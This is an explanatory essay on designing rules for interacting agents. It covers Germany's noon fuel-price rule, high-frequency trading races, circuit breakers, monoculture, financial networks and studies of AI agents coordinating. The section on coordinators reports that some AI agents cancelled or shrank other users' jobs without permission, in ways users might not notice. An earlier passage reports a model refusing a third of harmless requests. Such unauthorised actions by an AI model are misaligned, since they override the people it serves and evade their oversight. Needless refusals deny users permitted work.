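The increase may also have shrunk later. In *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, estimates that stations' petrol margins in May and June were only about 1.9 cents above their first-quarter average. The study, which examined how much of a temporary tax cut had reached drivers, used a different baseline and a narrower definition of the margin, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 6 cents. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a large and lasting effect.

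#### Prices posted and prices paid

The rule did make prices more predictable. According to the Bundeskartellamt, stations now change their prices about eight times a day. At noon the average price jumps by about 7.3%, or roughly 14 cents a litre at June's petrol prices. Nearly 80% of that increase is gone by 6 p.m., and fuel is cheapest just before the next noon.

According to AFP's *Kartellamt* (2026), Andreas Mundt, who heads the authority, objected that the ZEW and DICE study had data on prices but not on quantities. He said many drivers might have learned to fill up at the cheap time and gained from the rule. The objection is sound, because an average of posted prices weights quiet and busy hours equally. A driver who used to buy at seven in the morning, formerly the most expensive hour, may well pay less by waiting until just before noon.

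However, if Denter is right that prices rose at every hour, drivers who already bought in the evening, when fuel was cheapest, lost out, because even the lowest new price was higher than what they used to pay. Late morning is also an inconvenient time for most people with jobs, as the head of Germany's consumer federation pointed out.

#### Theories for and against the rule

Denter's model shows why a station might start the day with a high price even without competitors. Suppose a station with no costs can sell 4 − *p* units at price *p* when demand is low and 8 − *p* when it is high. If it can change its price freely, it charges 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. Now suppose that after noon it can lower its price but not raise it, that demand at noon is low, and that demand later is equally likely to be low or high. If it charges 2 at noon, it cannot charge 4 later, so it charges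 2.67 at noon instead.

The rule raises the station's noon price from 2 to 2.67 and lowers its average later price from 3 to 2.33, so the overall average price stays the same. Customers still gain overall, because they pay more when they want little fuel and less when they want a lot.

In Denter's model, the rule raises average prices only if high demand is likely enough, and far enough above low demand, for the station to charge the high-demand price at noon whatever the demand is. The station does this so that it can still charge that price later, even though no one buys at that price when demand is low. This could explain why posted prices rose, but not why drivers who still filled up at midday paid more. Denter expects the motive for starting high to be stronger when a day has more than two periods, and does not work out how competition would change the result.

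The best theoretical case for the rule comes from Siemroth (2026), in *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*. Two stations compete for drivers, of whom a share λ compare prices and the rest simply go to their local station. If *c* is the cost of a litre and τ measures how much drivers dislike travelling further, each station charges

price = *c* + τ/λ

Morning commuters are in a hurry and compare prices less, so prices are higher in the morning. Suppose τ is 30 cents, traffic is equal at both times, and all drivers compare prices in the evening but only three quarters do in the morning. Margins are then 30 cents in the evening and 40 in the morning, an average of 35. If a rule forces the stations to charge the same price at both times, the relevant λ is the average, seven eighths, and the margin is 34.3 cents. A station that wanted to cut its price in the evening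 would have to keep the low price during the profitable morning too.

Using German prices from February 2026, Siemroth calculates that allowing increases only at 11:00 would make the price completely flat and give a lower average price than allowing them only at any other hour. Morning commuters would pay less, and the drivers who now shop around in the evening would pay more.

But the possible gain is small. With the costs Siemroth assumes, average margins ranged from about 28 cents in the cheapest hour to 38 in the most expensive. With those margins, the formula limits the saving from a flat price to about 0.7 cents a litre, whatever the pattern of traffic. German stations, which can raise prices only at noon, an hour later than Siemroth recommends, also did not settle on anything like a flat price. They raised prices at noon and then cut them for hours, which looks more like the old cycle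 of undercutting with a fixed time for starting again.

#### The Austrian precedent

Austria's experience gave Germany some reason for optimism. Siemroth cites Becker and colleagues, who estimated what Austrian fuel prices would have been without the rule and found that it lowered them substantially in the short run. Dewenter and colleagues also concluded that the rule lowered prices. Bernhardt and colleagues suggest that greater transparency may have partly offset this benefit over time. Denter cites a less favourable laboratory experiment by Haucap and Müller, in which the Austrian rule tended to raise prices and profits. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* calls the Austrian evidence inconclusive.

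Even if the rule had clearly worked in Austria, it might not have worked in Germany. Germany publishes every station's prices instead of only the cheaper half, and pricing software has spread there since Austria introduced its rule.

#### Repeal or repair

Stations mostly followed the rule, so violations do not explain their higher margins. ZDFheute's *Kartellamt* reports that the broadcaster SWR counted about 60,000 suspected violations in the first three weeks. But the Bundeskartellamt found that only about 2.1% of price changes between April and June broke the rule, and most of those came within ten minutes of noon. Some family-run stations still trigger price changes by hand.

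By autumn the rule had few defenders. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) reports that the state of Schleswig-Holstein brought a proposal to abolish it to the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, and that the motoring association ADAC also wanted it gone. Bavaria's economy minister called the experiment a failure, according to epd's *Aiwanger*. dpa-AFX's *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026) reports that about two thirds of the independent stations in a trade association's survey also wanted to abolish the rule, although the ZEW and DICE researchers had found the largest margin increases among small suppliers. One possible reason for the stations' opposition is that some have changed their opening hours because they earn less at night.

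The rule was still in force in early December, and the economics ministry must report on its effects after one year. The cabinet has also approved a cap on fuel prices from January 2027. Hansen (2026), in *Bundesregierung beschließt Spritpreisdeckel*, reports that the economist Tomaso Duso expects the cap to trim the noon peak, but also expects stations to cut their prices less during the afternoon in response. In the Bundeskartellamt's *Quartalsbericht der Markttransparenzstelle für Kraftstoffe veröffentlicht* (2026), Mundt warns that if the cap is too high, sellers may use it as a common reference point instead of undercutting one another.

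### The race for outdated prices

Most stock exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive, so when news breaks, market makers have to race to cancel their outdated offers. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argues that this rule, not misconduct by any trader, causes the race.

Suppose a share is worth €100, and a market maker offers to buy it at €99.99 and sell it at €100.01. Good news raises the share's value to €100.10. Ten equally fast firms, including the market maker, see the news at the same moment. The market maker tries to cancel its offer to sell, and the other nine try to buy at €100.01. Each has a one in ten chance of being first, so the market maker loses 9 cents a share nine times out of ten, or 8.1 cents on average.

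It has to recover that loss from ordinary investors. If it makes nine ordinary trades for every such piece of news and earns one cent on each, it has 0.9 cents left after its losses. Each of the nine other firms also earns 0.9 cents on average, which is a tenth of 9 cents. No firm would gain by swapping roles, so a margin of one cent is an equilibrium. Investors pay 9 cents in total, and the ten firms share it equally.

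Each firm then has a reason to spend money on being faster. The first to buy better equipment wins every race until the others buy it too. Each firm then wins one race in ten again, but with higher costs. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which buying speed is the defection. Budish and colleagues illustrate it with gaps between the prices of an American share-index future in Chicago and a New York fund that tracks the same index. The typical gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

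#### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. Within the interval, arriving early brings no advantage.

In the example, the nine firms that want the outdated offer would now have to outbid one another. They would push the price up to about €100.10, so the market maker would get a fair price for the share even if it failed to cancel its offer. It would no longer need to charge investors a cent a trade to cover its losses, and with no other costs, competition would drive its margin towards zero. Being slightly faster would also be worth little. A firm a ten-thousandth of a second ahead of its rivals would benefit only when news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction, which happens one time in a thousand.

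Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured the scale of these races. Ordinary market data show who won a race but not who lost, so they obtained 43 days of the London Stock Exchange's message records from 2015, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. Shares in each of the largest companies had about one race a minute. The typical race lasted five to ten millionths of a second, and races accounted for about a fifth of all trading. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of wins and losses.

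The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price step. In total, the races cost investors about 50 pence on every £10,000 traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating them would reduce the cost of trading by 17%, and that they are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is the least certain, because they extrapolated it from a single exchange.

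There is less evidence on batch auctions. *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading* (Aldrich and López Vargas, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which people traded under both continuous trading and batch auctions. Batch auctions led to fewer attempts to exploit outdated prices, less spending on speed and lower trading costs.

Taiwan's stock exchange went in the opposite direction. After years of matching orders in batches, most recently every five seconds, it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. Its years of batch trading show that a large share market can run this way, but the switch is a poor test of whether batch auctions are better than continuous trading. It happened during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic, and the exchange introduced new order types on the same day. Five seconds is also fifty times as long as a tenth of a second, so investors could have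 disliked the wait even if shorter batches would work well.

#### Speed bumps

A *speed bump* delays orders but keeps trading continuous. Delaying every message equally would not affect the race, because the market maker's cancellation and the orders sent to beat it would all arrive later by the same amount. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, but it can update the prices of certain waiting orders without that delay. Those prices can therefore change before a faster trader is able to trade at the old ones.

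The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha went further in 2015 by imposing a random delay of one to three thousandths of a second on orders that accept an existing offer, while exempting some orders that post new ones. The delay gives market makers time to withdraw outdated prices, but also to avoid trading with ordinary investors. A pension fund that wants many shares often buys on several exchanges at once, and a market maker that sees the purchases elsewhere can withdraw its offer on Alpha before the fund's delayed order arrives.

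Researchers disagree about whether this harmed investors. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that market makers on Alpha gained while trading became more expensive on other exchanges. The Bank of Canada's *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson and colleagues, 2018) found no effect on market-wide trading costs. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the delay's effect is hard to isolate.

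### Stopping a cascade

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell so fast that only an automatic rule could have interrupted them in time. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the two main market regulators, markets were already nervous that afternoon when an investment fund began to sell 75,000 share-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The fund's program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

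High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. This raised trading volume even though there were very few new buyers, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

At 14:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. But the disruption had already spread to individual shares, some of which traded at a cent and others at $100,000. How much the fund was to blame remains disputed, partly because prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing deceptive orders that day.

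No single firm could have stopped the fall by pausing its own trading. A trader that stops buying protects itself but leaves everyone else with one fewer buyer. A pause gives buyers time to return only if it also applies to sellers.

#### Bands around individual shares

American exchanges responded with trading pauses for individual shares. In 2013 they began replacing these with *price bands*, which block trades at prices too far from the recent average. For most large companies' shares, trades during most of the day must stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

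Trading halts worked less well on 24 August 2015, when a sharp fall at the opening triggered 1,278 of them in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a collection of shares, and traders normally keep its price in line with theirs by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. This becomes risky when trading has stopped in the fund or in some of its shares, so pausing securities one by one made it harder to correct the funds' prices.

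#### China's four days

In January 2016, China introduced a rule for halting trading across its whole stock market. If an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, trading would stop for 15 minutes, and if the move reached 7%, the market would close for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell by 5% shortly after lunch. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about seven minutes. On 7 January, the index hit both limits within half an hour of the opening, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

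The approaching closure gave shareholders a reason to sell quickly. Suppose selling immediately costs a shareholder 1% because prices are temporarily low, while being unable to sell until the next day would cost 5% on average. Selling immediately is then better if the probability of a closure exceeds one in five. Each sale lowers prices and makes a closure more likely, which gives the next shareholder more reason to sell. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. As in the stag hunt, waiting is the best response only if enough others wait.

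China's weakening currency and a ban on sales by large shareholders that was about to expire also contributed to the fall. But they do not explain why selling was so rapid once the market had reached the first limit. The regulator acknowledged a magnet effect when it withdrew the rule.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that a circuit breaker can lower prices and increase volatility even before trading halts, and that it makes a halt more likely, which is known as the magnet effect. The effect seems to depend on the design. American markets halted four times in March 2020, each time after a 7% fall. A 13% fall would have triggered a second halt, and a 20% fall would have ended trading for the day. Prices did not reach the second limit on any of the four days, and a working group led by the exchanges found no significant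 magnet effect. After the first halt, American investors were still 13 percentage points away from a closure, while Chinese investors were only 2 points away.

### Deadlines that make agents hurry

The harmful halt in China and the disappointing noon rule in Germany both remove a valuable option for many hours at a moment that everyone can predict. A Chinese shareholder who waited too long could not sell until the next day, and a German station that sets its noon price too low cannot raise it until the next noon. Each therefore has a reason to overuse the option while it lasts, the shareholder by selling early and the station by charging too much.

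Batch auctions also have deadlines, but a trader who misses one waits only a tenth of a second for the next, and an order that arrives just in time gets the same price as one that arrived first. The five-second pause in Chicago was too short to be worth avoiding. A long delay can work too if agents gain nothing by acting before it starts. The American halts lasted 15 minutes, but investors knew they could trade again the same day.

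If the restaurants from the earlier example release a week's tables at noon on Monday and accept requests in order of arrival, the assistants will compete to be a thousandth of a second faster. If the restaurants instead collect requests for an hour and draw lots, speed no longer matters. An assistant could still improve its user's chances by entering the draw under ten names, so the restaurants would also need the deposit.

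## Changing who is connected and how alike the agents are

Agents may do the same thing at the same time because they are connected, so that one agent's action affects another. They may also do so because they are alike and respond in the same way to the same news, even without any contact. If every booking assistant in town runs on the same model, they may all pick the same restaurant for the same evening, and hiding their bookings from one another will not prevent it.

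Banks face both problems. When a bank fails, the banks that lent it money lose directly. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) also describes indirect contagion between institutions that hold the same assets. If one has to sell, the price falls and the others lose too, even if they owe each other nothing. A limit on lending between banks would not prevent that loss.

Being alike is sometimes useful, as when drivers making way for an ambulance all need to pull over to the same side, but it causes problems when agents need to spread out.

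### Nine jobs and two servers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) measured that loss in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Sixteen copies of one language model each have a job to run on one of two servers before a deadline. Server A is down for the first two rounds, then can take six jobs a round. Server B can take two a round throughout. The status report is two rounds late, so it still lists A as unavailable after A has recovered. Each agent's only goal is to get its own job done, and it cannot see the others' choices.

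In the main test, nine jobs remain and there is one round left. All nine agents see a record showing that A has just completed a job. If *m* of them choose A and the rest choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(*m*, 6) + min(9 − *m*, 2)

If all nine choose A, six jobs finish and B stands idle. If seven choose A and two choose B, eight finish.

The agents need no payment to keep to the better split, with seven on A and two on B, because it is an equilibrium. Each agent on A succeeds with probability 6/7, which would fall to 2/3 if it moved to B, and the two on B are certain to succeed. Having all nine on A is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could move to B and be certain to finish. The difficulty is deciding which two should move. Identical agents with identical information can only choose at random, and even with the best odds, a 74% chance of choosing A, they would finish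 only 7.40 jobs on average.

Most of the models did not choose a server at random. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and finished about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread its requests but favoured the smaller server, and finished 4.88 jobs. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were competing did not solve the problem, because all nine received the same warning and so were still alike.

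Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for. All nine agents in a group received the same number in one condition and different numbers in the other. Across all groups, each number appeared equally often in both conditions. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
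| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol's agents chose A 160 times out of 216 when they shared a number and 158 times when they did not, so sharing hardly changed their overall preference. It did change how the choices were distributed within each group. In another test, no Sol agent with a number below 0.7 chose B, but two thirds of those with a higher number did. Agents in a group that shared a number therefore tended to make the same choice, and some groups sent most of their requests to the server that could take only two.

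This remedy changes what each agent receives without changing the agents, but it works only if the model responds to the number. Haiku ignored it, and Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. Haiku did follow an explicit rule that sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and everyone else to A, which raised its average to 7.46. A looser rule gave orders only to the agents with low numbers. With Luna, many of the agents that were free to choose also went to B, and completions fell from 6.25 to 5.25.

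Crowding is also harmless when there is enough room or time. With *n* jobs, capacities *a* and *b*, and *h* rounds left, sending everyone to A wastes

min(*n*, *h*(*a* + *b*)) − min(*n*, *ha*)

jobs. That is two in the main test, but zero with only six jobs left or with a second round. Haiku's results matched the formula exactly. A designer therefore has to check whether demand exceeds capacity, because unanimous agents are not necessarily wasting anything.

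### Random signals in Internet routers

Internet engineers faced a similar problem three decades earlier. A router with a full queue discards the next packets to arrive, which often come from several senders. Those senders then all slow down at once, as TCP requires, and leave the link partly idle. Suppose ten senders each have ten packets in transit. Under a version of TCP common at the time, a sender that lost a packet went back to one packet in transit. Traffic would therefore fall from 100 packets to 10 if all ten senders lost a packet, but only to 91 if one did.

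In *Random Early Detection Gateways for Congestion Avoidance*, Floyd and Jacobson (1993) proposed that routers act earlier and at random. The router tracks the average length of its queue. Below a lower threshold it does nothing, and above an upper threshold it marks or drops every arriving packet. Between the thresholds, it marks or drops packets at random, with a probability that depends on the average queue length. Some senders then slow down while others carry on. A sender with half the traffic receives about half the marks or drops, and the router needs no record of each connection.

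Few networks adopted the method, even though each could do so separately and the senders did not have to change. Baker and Fairhurst (2015), in *IETF Recommendations Regarding Active Queue Management*, explain that random early detection works well with the right settings, but these proved hard to predict, so routers do not use it by default. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the Internet's technical standards, still wants routers to act before their queues fill, but now recommends methods that tune themselves. The rule that sent low numbers to server B has the same weakness. Its threshold of 0.22 suits nine agents and two places, and somebody would have to change it whenever the capacity changed.

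### One ranking for every employer

Agents that are too alike can also make worse decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate shared algorithm. One firm, picked at random, hires first, and the other then hires the highest remaining candidate on its list.

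Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order, a firm's average payoff is:

| | Other uses its own evaluator | Other uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Use own evaluator** | 6.21 | 6.14 |
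| **Use the algorithm** | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would do better if neither used it. This prisoner's dilemma arises because separate evaluators make different mistakes. If the shared algorithm ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person, but with separate evaluators, one firm may notice what the other missed. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% of the time when neither does.

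The firms lose less than half a percent here, but about 4% in another example from Kleinberg and Raghavan. The loss disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators. It also depends on how ranking errors arise. In one standard model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate ranking of its own.

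Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the price of anarchy is at most 2 for any number of firms and ranking methods, as long as no candidate has a negative value and each method is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. They find this reassuring, but the limit still allows the firms to lose half of the achievable value. A systematically biased algorithm would also break the condition on rankings, and the limit rises with the bias. Neither paper's result covers the older worry about monoculture, that a sudden failure in a shared system hits everyone who relies on it.

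### Small losses and large ones

Connections between agents can spread a loss thinly or pass it on to everyone. Suppose a bank fails and each of its lenders can lose 10 before failing too.

| Total loss | Two lenders | Ten lenders |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 each, both fail | 4 each, none fails |
| 150 | 75 each, both fail | 15 each, all ten fail |

Having more lenders is safer until the loss reaches 100, the most that ten of them can absorb together. Beyond that, each extra connection causes one more bank to fail. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, find the same reversal in a fuller model, in which banks that cannot collect what they are owed may fail to pay their own creditors. Dense connections make the system more stable when shocks are small, but more fragile once shocks pass a certain size.

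The best network therefore depends on which shocks to expect. According to the survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a network in which every bank is equally linked to every other is the most resilient if shocks are mostly small, but having no links is best if large shocks are likely. A regulator cannot switch between the two when a crisis begins, because the loans already exist. It also cannot rely on banks to form the best network themselves. In an earlier version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues (2013) show that a bank considers the effect of its failure on its immediate creditors, but not on the rest of the network.

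### What central clearing changed

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments redesigned part of this network. In 2009 the G20 countries agreed that standard derivatives, such as contracts that depend on interest rates, should go through *central clearing*. In central clearing, the two sides of a trade each deal with a clearing house instead of with each other. The clearing house takes collateral from both sides, and its members pay into a shared fund that covers losses beyond the collateral.

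Clearing cancels circular debts. If bank A owes B 10, B owes C 10 and C owes A 10, what each bank owes the clearing house equals what it is owed, so A's failure no longer costs B anything. Clearing can also contain a very large failure. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the London clearing house LCH wound down Lehman's interest-rate swaps, which had a face value of about $9 trillion, using only part of the collateral Lehman had posted.

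But clearing some contracts centrally can stop them from offsetting the rest. Suppose bank A owes bank B 100 on interest-rate contracts and B owes A 90 on credit contracts, with no collateral. If A fails, B loses only the difference of 10. If the banks clear just the credit contracts, B still has to pay 90 to the clearing house and can lose the full 100 that A owes it.

Clearing also moved risk to the centre of the network. In 2018 a Norwegian power trader defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm, and the loss used up about two thirds of the fund that the other members had paid into. They had not traded with him directly but still had to pay.

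Clearing also does not make banks less alike. When prices swing sharply, as in March 2020, clearing houses demand more collateral from many members at once. Members that hold the same assets may then have to sell them at the same time, which lowers prices further.

### A social network dominated by hubs

Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed the posts and comments of its 174,458 active agents. No one replied to 93.5% of the posts. Many threads had several participants, but a few very active agents dominated them, attracting comments from others who rarely interacted with one another. On an index that equals 1 when the members of a discussion are all equally active on the platform, Moltbook scored 0.41, compared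 with 0.52 for Reddit and 0.69 for face-to-face contacts at a conference.

Lu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the shape of the network rather than the ability of the agents, and recommend small group discussions and limits on hubs. The pattern is clear, but the evidence for its cause is weaker. Moltbook differs from the other networks both in its members and in how it selects and displays posts, so, as they acknowledge, its feed could be the cause. They also tested 22 language models and report that the index hardly varied between them, but this was inevitable because the researchers decided who talked to whom. The models' behaviour varied enormously, with the share of agents that adopted a proposed convention ranging from almost none to almost all under the same conditions.

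Group discussion does not always help a new behaviour spread. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, a norm that started with 5% of agents reached about 91% when agents interacted in pairs. It almost died out in groups of three or five, where an agent adopted it only if most of the group already had. Hubs can also be useful. In Ilami and Heydari's games, a network with a few hubs did best wherever the network's structure made a difference.

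### Six changes to a simulated social network

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a social network of 500 language-model agents, each playing a person from an American election survey. The agents could post, repost and follow one another. Half of each agent's feed came from accounts it followed, and half from popular posts by strangers.

The agents soon sorted themselves by party, with only about 8% of their links crossing party lines. A tenth of them held at least three quarters of all followers, and strongly partisan agents were slightly more popular than the rest. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes:

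| Change | Main benefit | Drawback or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in order of time | Most popular account fell from 203 followers to 56 | Strongly partisan agents gained influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Attention was somewhat more equal | Parties stayed just as separate |
| Favour posts from the other party | Almost none | Agents still engaged with their own side |
| Favour empathetic and reasoned posts | Partisan agents lost influence, and cross-party links rose to about 13% | Attention became more concentrated |
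| Hide follower and repost counts | Almost none | Agents followed and reposted more |
| Hide biographies | Almost none | Parties stayed just as separate |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems come mainly from how reposting builds the network, and much less from ranking algorithms. This fits the division between parties, which persisted under every change, but it fits the inequality of attention less well, because the original feed promoted popular posts and removing that preference made attention much more equal.

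The researchers deliberately made the changes more extreme than a real platform would accept, so they treat the effects as upper limits. That is reasonable only if the agents behave enough like people, which is hard to check. The simulation also did not measure whether users would enjoy the altered platform or leave it.

Getting users to read different posts may be easier, since it does not require them to change whom they follow. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulated 13,835 users and tested ways to interest them in verified news. Adding news posts, moving them up the feed and attaching celebrity cues all increased engagement, and moving them up worked best. The researchers could compare the effect of adding posts with a study of real people, which pointed in the same direction.

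### One coordinator for everyone

The most drastic way to change a network of agents is to replace them with a single agent that acts for everyone. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared such a coordinator with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. They used four settings in which the users' requests competed:

- researchers sharing a computing budget too small for all their jobs
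- programmers trying to get their corrections into a shared program before a deadline
- urgent patients seeking appointments at a fully booked clinic
- people sharing a food order or a booking, one of whom has a special request

The coordinator did better in all four. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, then Claude Sonnet 5. The first two rows show the percentage of the best achievable value. The third shows how often the clinic both saw an urgent patient in time and found a new appointment for the patient who lost their slot.

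| Setting | Separate agents | Coordinator | Separate agents with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30, 12 | 64, 32 | Better than the coordinator with four or eight users |
| Program corrections | 81, 78 | 92, 93 | 97, 97 |
| Clinic | 71, 65 | 84, 74 | 95, 92 |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did.

The gap depended on the model and on how information arrived. When patients at the clinic gave the relevant facts over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol's teams fell 36 points short of its coordinator, but Qwen3.8-max's teams fell short by only 8. When patients gave all the facts in one call, GPT-5.6-terra's teams did as well as its coordinator. Opus 5's clinic teams succeeded more often when they could not send messages (81%) than when they could (70%), perhaps because the shared patient notes already contained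 what they needed. In the computing task, however, its teams achieved only 7% of the best possible value without messages.

Each setting also needed its own remedy. In the computing task, agents in larger teams often did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a team lead that ranked jobs by value helped, even when the lead could only give advice. At the clinic, the best remedy was instructions that told agents not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day appointment.

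With shared orders and bookings, putting one agent in charge of the final step barely helped. The agent completing the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it had not yet read it. The researchers therefore kept a separate agent for each user but blocked the final step until the agent completing it had read its messages. When they reran failed attempts with this check, Opus 5's teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%.

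### Power and single points of failure

A coordinator has to decide whose needs matter most. In the computing task, the researchers assigned a value to every job and scored the total, so a high score does not show that each user would accept the result. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A coordinator can sacrifice one user's job for another's without overriding any other agent, so the users may never find out.

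The simulated users also described their needs honestly, but real users have a reason to exaggerate if a coordinator favours whoever seems most urgent. A language model that weighs written requests may give them that reason, unlike the clearinghouse for hospital posts.

Centralisation also changes how failures are distributed. Suppose any agent has a 1% chance of making a serious error. If sixteen users each have their own agent and the agents' errors are independent, the agents almost never all fail together. If one coordinator serves all sixteen users, everyone is affected one time in a hundred, although the average number of users harmed is the same. But copies of the same model don't make independent errors, and one misleading message could fool all sixteen. Giving each user a separate agent may protect them much less than it seems to, unless the agents also differ.

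A common coordinator benefits researchers who share a computing budget, but some agents should not have one. Landlords who let the same program set all their rents, for example, could use it to run a cartel.

Where a coordinator makes sense, it may need very little power. For the two servers, Ezaki and colleagues suggest an AI that assigns each job to a server, though they have not yet compared it with an ordinary scheduling program. With such a coordinator, the agents could finish all eight jobs every time. Sol and Gemini finished 7.25 on average when each agent had a different number, so putting one program in charge of everyone's work would add less than one job on average.

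## Moving a population to a better equilibrium and keeping it there

In a social dilemma, better behaviour lasts only as long as the rule that supports it. Suppose the restaurants charge deposits for a year, the assistants stop hoarding tables, and the restaurants then drop the deposits. Hoarding will return, because an assistant gives its user more choice by holding ten tables, however many the other assistants hold.

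In a coordination game, a temporary rule can be enough to move a population to a better equilibrium and keep it there. If drivers disagree about which side to pull over to for an ambulance, a city could fine those who pull to the left. Once nearly everyone pulls to the right, it can abolish the fine, since a driver who went back to the left would only block the road. But the city has to know how many drivers must switch before it can safely end the fine.

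### The tipping point of the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, a shared stag earns each hunter 4, hunting stag alone earns 0 and hunting hare always earns 3, so hunting stag is the better choice only if the chance of meeting another stag hunter is above three quarters (4 × ¾ = 3). In a large population whose members pair up at random, that chance is the share who hunt stag, so three quarters is the population's *tipping point*. If a sponsor gets 700 out of 1,000 hare hunters to switch and then leaves, those 700 do better by going back to hare, but if it gets 800 to switch, the other 200 do better by joining them. The prisoner's dilemma has no tipping point, because defecting earns more whatever the share of cooperators.

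A permanent change in payoffs can reduce the temporary push needed. If a shared stag were worth 6 to each hunter instead of 4, the tipping point would fall from three quarters to one half.

These figures are for agents that know how many others hunt stag. Suppose each agent instead remembers only its last twelve partners, plays its best response to them, and tosses a coin when it is indifferent. If the sponsor leaves when 80% hunt stag, many agents will by chance remember fewer than nine stag hunters and will switch to hare. The share hunting stag falls to 68% after everyone has met twelve new partners, to 32% after twelve more, and soon to almost zero. With memories this short, the sponsor has to stay until about 87% hunt stag.

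### A committed quarter

Chance encounters can also help a minority to change the majority. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested this with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, group members paired up at random, and both partners typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they did not. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used the same alternative name.

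In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, the attempt failed. A few people switched but later went back to the old name, and on average only 6% of the others were using the new one at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, most of the others adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate was enough to change the outcome from failure to success.

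A committed quarter of the population can be enough to spread a new name, even though the name is the better choice only when more than half of one's partners use it. In the simple model with twelve remembered partners, about 3% of the rest will happen to have met enough of the committed quarter to switch. Other people then meet these converts as well as the committed group, so more switch, until nearly everyone has. With a committed fifth, the process stops after fewer than 2% have switched. The *critical mass*, the share that must adopt a new behaviour before the rest follow, is about 24% in this model. Centola and colleagues calculated 24.3% for large populations, using a memory length they had estimated from their participants' choices.

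They do not expect 25% to hold everywhere. Applying the same model to the stag hunt shows how much depends on the payoffs:

| Change | Share of partners at which switching pays | Committed share needed |
|---|---|---|
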